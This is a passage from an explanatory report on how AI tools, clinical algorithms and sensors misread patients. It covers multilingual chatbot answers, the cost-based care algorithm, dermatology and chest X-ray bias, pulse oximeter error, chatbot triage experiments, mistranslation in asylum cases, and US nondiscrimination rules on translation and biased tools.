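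Larger models can also be useful in poor countries. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. They compared answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2, with those from local clinicians. According to a summary on the website CHW Central, the models generally gave better answers than the clinicians at far lower cost, and their answers were only slightly worse in the local language.

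A health worker with a phone signal could therefore put a patient's question to a much better model than one that runs offline. A clinic without a signal may have to choose between a small model and none. If the small model's Hausa answers are harmful a quarter of the time, going without one may be safer. Testing the small model in English would not reveal the harmful Hausa answers, and neither would testing a larger model from the same company.

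### Language and health literacy together

People who ask in another language may also differ in education and in how they phrase a question. To separate these effects, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, wrote 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. They made formal and colloquial versions of each, and versions that suggested high or low health literacy. The low-literacy versions used fewer medical terms and were less clearly organised. The researchers also varied the opening and framing, and gave the resulting 4,320 prompts to five models.

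A language model scored how much important information each answer left out, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Low-literacy wording worsened the score by 0.12 points on average, and all five models showed this effect. Answers to low-literacy wording also contained fewer concrete next steps, although two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. Colloquial wording by itself made almost no difference to how much information the models left out.

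Chinese questions received slightly fuller answers than English ones on average. The exception was Llama 3.3, which gave less full answers in Chinese when the other features of the question stayed the same. Low literacy had about the same effect in both languages. These results are reassuring about Chinese, but Chinese has plenty of training text, so they offer little evidence about Hausa or Zulu.

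Literacy had a consistent but small effect, and the difference between the best and worst models was nearly seven times as large. Some of the questions asked about biological mechanisms, such as how bone-dissolving cells become active after menopause. A person who asks about this in everyday words may want less detail, but leaving out when to see a doctor would be harder to defend.

Health answers can be factually correct and still be inadequate or hard to use. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) found that models' accuracy in Nepali was promising, but concluded that their answers needed to be more adequate, more concise and easier to use. A test that counts only correct facts would miss these faults.

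### Should the answer be the same in every language?

Most of these comparisons assume that a correct answer in English is also correct in translation. Bui and colleagues found in a survey that medical professionals were divided over this assumption, and they reviewed the arguments on both sides.

Those who want consistent answers across languages can point out that a drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks. If a model gives two people in the same town different doses because one asked in Hindi, it has served at least one of them poorly. Language is also a poor guide to a person's circumstances. A question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. A model that chose a treatment based on language alone would often apply the wrong country's rules. Accepting differences as cultural could give developers an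 excuse for bad answers, a risk that Bui and colleagues acknowledge.

Supporters of adaptation reply that medical standards differ between countries, even when doctors have the same evidence. American guidelines base decisions about osteoporosis treatment on bone density and a risk calculator that uses about 10 factors. Guidelines in German-speaking countries use a calculator with more than 50 factors. A German answer that differs from the American one may therefore be right.

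Good advice can also score badly when evaluators treat one country's answer as the universal standard. Bui and colleagues describe a test of a chatbot that gave Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost points for dietary advice that didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and for breastfeeding advice that left out American federal law.

These are strong objections to using American answers everywhere, but they mostly concern where a patient lives, not which language the patient speaks. A Hausa speaker in London, for example, would need advice that fits British guidelines. The Hausa experiment avoided the problem by scoring both the English and the Hausa answers against Nigerian guidelines. If the answer depends on where someone lives and the model doesn't have that information, it should request it.

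In the survey, 57% of medical professionals in the United States preferred adaptation, compared with 35% in Germany. Respondents had to choose one general position, so the survey can't show how many would want the same drug doses everywhere but different advice on screening.

It is harder to decide from a patient's location what a model should say about traditional medicine. Gabriel and colleagues wanted models to direct patients from traditional remedies to effective treatment without dismissing their question. Another benchmark in the review, *Africa Health Check*, criticises models for defaulting to Western treatments when many Africans rely on herbal medicine for primary care. A harmless local remedy may be reasonable for a mild complaint, but the case for the standard drugs is very strong for tuberculosis, because patients who stop them early can develop resistant infections.

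Even when the treatment should be the same, the explanation may need to change. In workshops in Latin America, citizens and health professionals said that useful advice also depends on money, distance and how families make decisions. A patient who needs hospital care today should be told so in any language, but one who lives a day's journey away also needs to know what to do on the way.

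## What goes wrong in medical images, sensors and records?

AI systems in medicine also learn from billing records, photographs, sensor readings and X-rays. Faults in these data lead systems to misread patients, even though the patient says nothing that a system could mishear or take too literally. The best-documented case is the care algorithm that used cost as a proxy label, because researchers could compare its predictions with how ill the patients were.

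### Cost in place of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing time and appointments through special programmes. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (KFF Health News, 2019) named Optum as the tool's maker. The study used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

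The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for extra help, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

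The algorithm predicted costs with almost no racial bias. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so accurate cost predictions understated how sick they were. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work, distrust and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

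To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same records, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| What the algorithm learned to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
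| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. But that group then accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

In a better-known estimate from the same paper, removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, using the illnesses each patient turned out to have. No algorithm has that information in advance, so 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

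Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading".

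This is strong evidence of a fault in software that was guiding care at the time. However, the 84% reduction comes from rerunning the analysis on past records, not from counting who got help afterwards. Cost was the usual label across the industry in 2019, so similar products probably had the same fault, but these results can't show which ones still have it.

Other kinds of records can also lead to errors. KFF describes clinic scheduling software that used past missed appointments, employment and postcode, and left Black patients waiting 33% longer than others. It also cites a suicide prediction model that detected 62% of suicides among White patients but only 10% among Black patients.

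### Photographs of darker skin

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) measures how the shortage of pictures of darker skin affects diagnostic software. Its dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images, contains 656 photographs of light, medium and dark skin, each with a diagnosis confirmed by laboratory tests on tissue.

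They scored three existing models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless growth. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The models had scored 0.88 to 0.94 in their original tests, but only 0.56 to 0.67 on the new photographs.

The models did worse on dark skin than on light, but this can't account for all of the fall, because the collection also contains pictures of light skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, according to the published version of the study. They often label the pictures that models learn from, so some of the few pictures of dark skin may also be mislabeled.

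Later studies mostly find a gap, though its size varies. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a December 2025 review that combined earlier results, found an AUC 0.07 lower for darker skin, the difference between 0.90 and 0.83. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) tested SkinGPT-4, a model that describes and diagnoses skin photographs, on common conditions such as eczema and psoriasis. Its scores differed by 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest skin.

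General chatbots can show the gap too. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a 2025 test in which ChatGPT-4o was significantly less accurate about melanoma on darker skin. The test used 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

The evidence on consumer products is weaker. In January 2026, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reported how ChatGPT and three phone apps each diagnosed 34 images from each of three skin-tone groups. Together they were right 25.0% of the time on the lightest skin, 22.1% on medium skin and 18.4% on the darkest. The difference between the lightest and darkest groups, 34 correct answers out of 136 compared with 25, could easily be due to chance. It is more certain that the products performed poorly for every group. They were wrong three times out of four even on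 the lightest skin, and on average they recognised fewer than half of the malignant growths as malignant.

### Skin tone or unfamiliar disease?

Patients at clinics in poorer countries often have both darker skin and different diseases from those in the training pictures. A model might therefore fail on a dark-skinned patient with eczema because of the skin tone, the eczema, or both. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effects of skin tone and disease.

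Researchers trained one model on 35,346 images of skin growths, mostly cancers and harmless look-alikes, and compared it with two broader dermatology models and one general image model. They froze all four and trained a simple classifier on top of each. They used Diverse Dermatology Images to measure the effect of skin tone. To measure the effect of unfamiliar diseases, they used another American collection, mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions that aren't growths.

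The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each category. The cancer model scored 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. Across the four models, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was only 0.10 to 0.18, and the worst-scoring group varied. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin and the general model on the darkest.

These numbers make the contrast look larger than it is. The skin-tone test was a yes-or-no question, where guessing scores 0.5, while the disease tests had seven or eight categories, where guessing scores about 0.13. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the cancer model's score falls by about 0.49 on unfamiliar diseases, and its skin-tone gap is about 0.28. Some of that fall may also come from the difference in image type, because the cancer model learned from close-ups taken through a special magnifier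 and the pictures of unfamiliar diseases were ordinary photographs.

The skin-tone result is also uncertain because each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and with so few, chance alone can produce a gap of around 0.1. The experiment supports collecting pictures of more diseases, but it is weak evidence that skin tone hardly matters. Kunwor and colleagues also cite Rikhye and colleagues' 2025 study of a working teledermatology system, in which errors depended more on the type of skin condition than on the patient's demographic group.

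Most large image collections don't record skin tone, which is part of the difficulty. Researchers who add it usually use the Fitzpatrick scale, but *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* points out that doctors designed this scale to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, not its colour. Evidence about human performance is also limited. In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) searched 3,724 articles and found only 16 studies that met their criteria for comparing doctors' or medical students' accuracy on darker and lighter skin.

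### Oxygen readings that are too high

Sensors can introduce errors even when the data includes everyone. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light.

Makers of pulse oximeters, which use light to estimate blood oxygen, calibrate them on healthy volunteers whose oxygen they have lowered. Aoki, Barrant and colleagues (2023) explain in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* that volunteers' oxygen can be lowered only so far, so makers extrapolate to lower levels. This can cause errors in the sickest patients, especially those with dark skin.

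Britain's health service has issued devices with this fault. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, published in January 2026, tested the five models that NHS England supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. At the same true oxygen level, all five gave higher readings for darker skin. When oxygen was high, the devices tended to read too low, so this made the readings more accurate. Below a level that varied by device, they read too high, and darker skin increased the error. As a result, the devices missed low oxygen much more often in people with darker skin, but gave fewer false alarms for them.

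*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* summarises two earlier hospital studies that found a similar pattern. In one, oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black intensive care patients as in White ones. In the other, when COVID-19 patients' true oxygen level was 85% to 89%, oximeters read too high by an average of 5.8 percentage points for Asian patients, 3.9 for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients. At a true level of 87%, their readings would average about 93%, 91% and 89%, so a rule that gave oxygen only when the reading was below 92% would miss the typical Asian patient.

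*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* examined five large American hospital databases and found that patients whose low blood oxygen pulse oximeters had missed were more likely to die in hospital, after adjusting for age, sex and organ function. Delayed treatment could explain this, but so could differences in illness that the databases didn't record.

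Not every device has a large error. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* analysed over 10,000 readings from nine studies of a single device. The only significant difference between dark and light skin was 0.28 percentage points, at very low oxygen levels. Many hospital studies combine readings from several makers' devices, so their averages may not hold for a particular oximeter.

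### From the sensor to the model

Hospital records include oximeter readings, so errors in those readings can affect a model trained on the records. If the reading is an input, for example in software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, some dark-skinned patients will look healthier than they are. The reading can also determine the label, as when a model learns to predict which patients need oxygen from records of who received it. Doctors will have withheld oxygen from some patients because of a falsely high reading, so the model will learn that such patients don't need it, and a test against the same records won't reveal the error.

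Better labels solve only part of the problem. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* describes models that estimate the oxygen pressure in a patient's blood from an oximeter reading, using blood tests as the correct answers. The best model's typical error was 88.7 for Black patients, about 5% higher than the 84.6 for White patients. The models still did better than older formulas for both groups. The gap is small, and these figures don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. But the same reading of 92% can correspond to different oxygen levels in different patients, and a model with no other information can get the estimate wrong.

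Formulas can have the same effect as a faulty sensor. KFF notes that laboratories calculated kidney function differently for Black patients, which kept many of them from getting a transplant. Health care organisations have been dropping such adjustments, but a model trained on older results can still learn them.

### Missed diagnoses on chest X-rays

Some newer medical models, called vision-language models, learn from images and text together, without a separate label for each disease. One of them, CheXzero, learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on about 859,000 images in five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

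They looked mainly at underdiagnosis, where the model labels a sick person healthy. In the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40, and Black women had especially high rates. Among women, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80. In the Spanish collection, the gap between men and women was over 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was over 20 points for 45 of them.

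Unequal rates of missed illness don't by themselves prove that a model misreads a group. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with lung cancer screening in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is above 2%, they miss 44% of Hispanic people with the disease and 10% of Black people with it, because more of the Hispanic patients have low estimated risks. Equalising the rates would mean screening many Hispanic people for whom screening is expected to do more harm than good. Similarly, young adults with lung disease may have fainter signs on an X-ray than older people.

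On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero was about as accurate overall as three radiologists, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three common findings, but its gaps between groups were larger than theirs. If faint signs fully explained CheXzero's gaps, the radiologists should have had similar ones.

This comparison is much less certain than the paper suggests. If the 666 images have the same mix of patients as the full Stanford collection, only about 36 are of Black patients and about 15 are of Black women, with even fewer in each group for any given disease. The paper's p-values, some as small as 10^−206, seem to come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as new evidence.

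A second vision-language model gave similar results. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, reports that chest X-ray studies have repeatedly found such gaps. Many of these studies use the same Boston and Stanford collections, so their findings are only partly independent. CheXzero is a research model, so its results don't show how large the gap is in products that hospitals use.

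Current general-purpose models show a less consistent pattern. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in June 2026 on 286 teaching cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. With a simple prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons and was lower for Black patients in four of them. When the models reasoned step by step, no significant differences remained.

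### Do models use race as a shortcut?

One possible cause of these gaps is that models can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists can't normally do this. When Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to try, the three did little better than chance.

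Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations for how the models recognised race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. The models still recognised race after the researchers removed the information about bone density, and they usually needed only a ninth of the image. The researchers did not find out which features the models used.

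A model could use this ability as a shortcut, relying on an easy clue that goes with a disease in its training data instead of on signs of the disease itself. Suppose the training records list pneumonia in 20% of White patients and 10% of Black patients, and a shadow on the lung triples the odds. A model that takes race into account will then estimate the risk as:

White patient: odds of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or a 43% chance

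Black patient: odds of 0.11 × 3 = 0.33, or a 25% chance

If the software raises an alarm at an estimated 30% risk of pneumonia, it will flag the White patient and not the Black patient, although their X-rays look the same. The estimates are correct if the recorded difference in pneumonia rates is real, but if doctors missed more pneumonia in Black patients, the model will underestimate those patients' risk too.

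Researchers disagree about whether models recognise race itself. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex well, even at other hospitals, but were much less accurate about race. The researchers concluded that the models were guessing race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. This may not apply to X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues found that such characteristics explained little of the models' ability to predict race.

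A model can contain information about a patient's race without using it in a diagnosis. CheXzero never learned to predict race, but Yang and colleagues could extract it from the model's internal numbers with an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. They suggest that this information might cause the missed diagnoses. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found differences in another X-ray model's internal features in 10 of 12 comparisons by sex or race. Neither result proves that the models use race to make diagnoses.

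A more direct, paired test would require two X-rays that differ only in the signs of race, but nobody knows what those signs are. Yang and colleagues instead put the patient's race, sex or age into the text prompt. This reduced the gaps for some findings, such as cloudy areas in the lung, but not for pneumonia.

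## What happens to people who are misread?

Most experiments on misreading measure only the system's output, such as the number of wrong words in a transcript or the difference in a model's advice on two versions of a message. Nobody acts on that output in the experiment, so any harm is presumed. A patient who gets worse advice because of how they write might stay at home with a dangerous illness, but they might also ignore the advice, ask again or ring a doctor. Researchers would need to follow patients to find out what they do.

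Hospital records show that a care algorithm trained on costs gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Other records link low oxygen levels that oximeters missed to more deaths, though differences in illness might explain the link. Both findings concern real patients, but neither involved a system misunderstanding what someone said. For chatbots, the best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in which people made decisions about invented illnesses.

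### Ten illnesses and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong and where to go for care. The experiment ran in Britain between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

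The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. In up to two scenarios each, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice.

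The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares these answers with what the models told participants.

| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Named a relevant condition, model alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

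The people using these models did much worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. The group without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which would raise a one-in-three chance to about 47%. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the illness was.

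The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between people and models on naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, because everyone picked one of five options. The gap was smaller on that task, and not statistically significant for Llama 3.

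These results matter because people are switching from search engines to chatbots. Flashman (2026) reports in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that this change came up repeatedly at patient safety workshops in October. In the experiment, people who used chatbots did no better than the search group, yet those who used GPT-4o were more willing than the search group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

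### Where the conversations broke down

The table shows that GPT-4o named a relevant condition 95% of the time when it had all the facts, but only 66% of the time when a participant supplied them. In about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants were hardly any better at choosing among them, since 39% of the conditions they finally named were on the list.

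Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out facts that the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, they focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the most alarming example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned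 that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue, but the second message also described an emergency.

Some participants corrected the AI themselves. One, whose scenario described a kidney stone, noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and steered it back to the correct answer. Correcting an AI takes some confidence, and other participants deferred to it, including one who explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

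### How much of this comes from training data?

The misreading of particular groups probably explains little of the difficulty people had in the experiment. All participants had to speak English, and the researchers recruited a sample resembling the British population, so the main results describe difficulties that ordinary users share. Leaving out a symptom and ignoring a correct suggestion are both problems of conversation. The main analysis did not compare dialects or accents.

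A few errors look more like misreadings. In one conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency line. This error probably came from training text from other countries, though the model may also have had no information about where the participant was. The opposite answers about the headache resemble the changes in triage advice that rewording can cause. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how common either kind of error is.

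The experiment suggests why a gap between groups in a model's answers may poorly predict the gap in what people do. Suppose a dialect lowers the share of conversations in which a model mentions the right condition from 69% to 59%. If half of those mentions reach the person's final answer, the gap in final answers is 5 points instead of 10. But if speakers of the dialect also find the replies harder to use, so that only a third of the mentions reach their final answers, the shares become about 35% and 20%, a gap of 15 points. Only an experiment with speakers of both varieties could show which happens.

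Tests without human participants did not predict how people fared. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios. These differences are a reason for caution about the many studies of misreading that use simulated patients.

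The participants were acting, however, and people who are in pain and frightened might give more detail or less. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones score higher on medical tests and may generate better questions, but Bean and colleagues point out that higher scores don't necessarily lead to better results for users.

### Repeating oneself

The first cost of being misheard is usually effort. Suppose people had to repeat each failed snippet of speech until it worked, with the same chance of failure (p) every time:

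repeats per 100 snippets = 100 × p / (1 − p)

In Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 test, 23% of transcripts were useless for Black speakers, compared with 1.6% for white speakers. At those rates, Black speakers would need about 30 repeats to get 100 usable transcripts, and white speakers fewer than two. This is only a rough guide to the extra work, because real users may give up or speak more clearly the second time.

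*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) drew on diaries that 30 African Americans kept about voice technology. Errors made participants think about their race and where they came from, and feel that the technology was not made for people like them. Many changed how they spoke to be understood. If developers later train systems on recordings of such users, the recordings may contain less of the dialect than the users' normal speech does.

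Unlike the diaries, *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel, Devireddy and colleagues, 2023) had a comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few. Black participants who encountered many errors were more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem than those who encountered few, but white participants showed no such pattern. Since the errors were programmed, the difference must lie in what the errors meant to the person, perhaps because Black users had more experience of being misunderstood. The experiment measured feelings just after the conversation, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

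### What patient navigators expect

People who speak little English could gain a great deal from AI translation, but they also have the most trouble checking it. Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Beyond Language*, studied this group indirectly by interviewing 14 patient navigators, such as caseworkers, interpreters and medical students, who help Spanish-speaking patients use American health care. They chose navigators partly because patients might be reluctant to share sensitive information with an outsider. They showed the navigators six short picture stories about imagined AI tools and asked how their clients would react.

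Several navigators described misunderstandings between Spanish speakers. A school liaison from Mexico tried to talk about seizures with a Guatemalan child, who described the condition as "falling asleep". Some Guatemalan patients mainly speak a Mayan language such as Q'anjob'al, but ask for Spanish because a Spanish interpreter is easier to get. The clinic's records then list the wrong language. A developer who used such records to check whether a tool worked for Spanish speakers would have biased data.

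Some people also withhold information from the clinic because they are afraid. Many of the navigators' clients are undocumented immigrants, and some avoid getting even a driving licence because it would put them in a government database. Most navigators thought their clients would tell a chatbot about symptoms but would hesitate to give an address or log in to an account that saved the conversation. One disagreed, saying that many of the families he helped could not read well in Spanish and rarely thought about privacy.

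Difficult technology leads some people to give up. A social worker described clients whose old phones ran health apps slowly or not at all, which added to the stress of being ill. A home visitor made a leaflet with a code that families could scan to hear information in Q'anjob'al, but many did not know how to scan it. People who stop using a tool also stop appearing in its data, so its developers may see only the users for whom it works.

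Lost trust can take a long time to repair. One medical student recalled patients who stopped taking blood pressure tablets after friends told them the tablets caused dizziness. The clinic had to explain the side effect again, win back the patients' trust and sometimes prescribe a different drug. No AI was involved, but a mistranslated warning could have the same effect. Another medical student thought AI translation really worked only for bilingual people, who can spot its errors.

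The navigators also saw benefits. A chatbot might spare patients the embarrassment of describing a condition to a stranger, and a translation tool could help when no interpreter is free. Human help has limits too, since interpreters at one clinic must translate word for word and may not step in when they notice a misunderstanding. All the navigators thought AI could improve their clients' wellbeing if they had proper support.

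These are informed predictions about imagined tools, from people who speak for patients. They identify harms to look for but can't show how often patients experience them. Huang and colleagues also warn against applying the findings to all Spanish-speaking patients with limited English.

### A false record that lasts

A wrong entry in a medical record can keep doing harm, whereas a wrong answer in a conversation may do none after the conversation ends. If an AI scribe lists a medicine the patient has stopped taking as a new one, a second doctor may blame the drug for a new symptom, and a third may see that the two notes agree. An invented sentence in a transcript is also hard to challenge once the recording is gone. Researchers have counted such errors in notes, but there is little evidence on how many later affect treatment.

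In asylum cases, a false record can harm an applicant simply by differing from a later one. Officials often have no witness to question, so they judge the applicant's credibility partly by comparing the written application with their statements in interviews.

Andrew Deck described such a case for the news site Rest of World in 2023. A Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan told American officials that she had gone through an event alone, but her written statement suggested that others were with her. A judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. A human translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The same year, the Guardian reported that a tool had translated "mi jefe", a woman's colloquial term for her father, as "my boss". She was fleeing her father's abuse. Her application failed, although the report does not establish that the mistranslation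 was the reason.

Both accounts came through a network of volunteer translators, who see the cases that go wrong. The accounts show that machine translation can contribute to a refusal, but not how often it does, or whether human interpreters would have made fewer errors overall.

### American rules on translation

More than 25 million people in the United States have limited English. Their main protection in health care is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination on grounds including race, national origin, sex, age and disability. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that national origin can include a person's main language. The law covers nearly every organisation in the health care system, including hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money.

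A 2024 rule under this law deals directly with machine translation. According to the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, a qualified human translator must check the translation in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The third situation would cover many idioms of distress. The duty is also fairly easy to enforce, because it depends on whether a qualified person checked the text, and nobody has to prove that an error harmed the patient.

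It is less clear whether the regulations cover speech. Youdelman and de Kervor count spoken machine translation as covered, but Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes official guidance that describes machine translation as "text based". Either way, a human can't check a live translation before the patient hears it. The same regulations require a hospital to offer a qualified interpreter whenever a patient needs interpretation, so a translation app alone would not normally be enough. In an emergency, staff may use an unqualified interpreter if no qualified one is immediately available.

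The wording also makes it unclear whether the duty to check applies when a hospital's chatbot writes its own reply in Spanish, because a translator would have no English source to compare the reply with.

### American rules on biased tools

The 2024 rule also applies the ban on discrimination to AI and clinical algorithms, as McDermott's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* notes. The rule calls these "patient care decision support tools", which according to Fierce Healthcare include tools for diagnosis, risk prediction, treatment planning and allocating resources. Health care organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A search for such inputs would have missed the algorithm that used cost in place of illness, because it did not use race as an input,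 but the general ban would still apply.

A federal court weakened these protections in October 2025, when it struck down the parts of the rule on gender identity in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. In June 2026, the government confirmed that it would not enforce those parts, but that the rest of the rule remained in force, including the duty to check machine translations and the ban on discriminatory tools (Federal Register, 2026).

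The other change affects Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Regulations under Title VI used to prohibit disparate impact, which is when a practice puts one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for disparate impact with immediate effect. HHS will still consider statistical differences between groups, but only as part of the evidence that discrimination was intentional.

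This matters because AI systems usually misread one group more than another without anyone intending it. A hospital may buy a speech recogniser in good faith and find that it fails Black patients twice as often. Under the old regulations, officials could have acted on that disparity. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) concludes that people with such complaints now have effectively no recourse under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue over disparate impact themselves.

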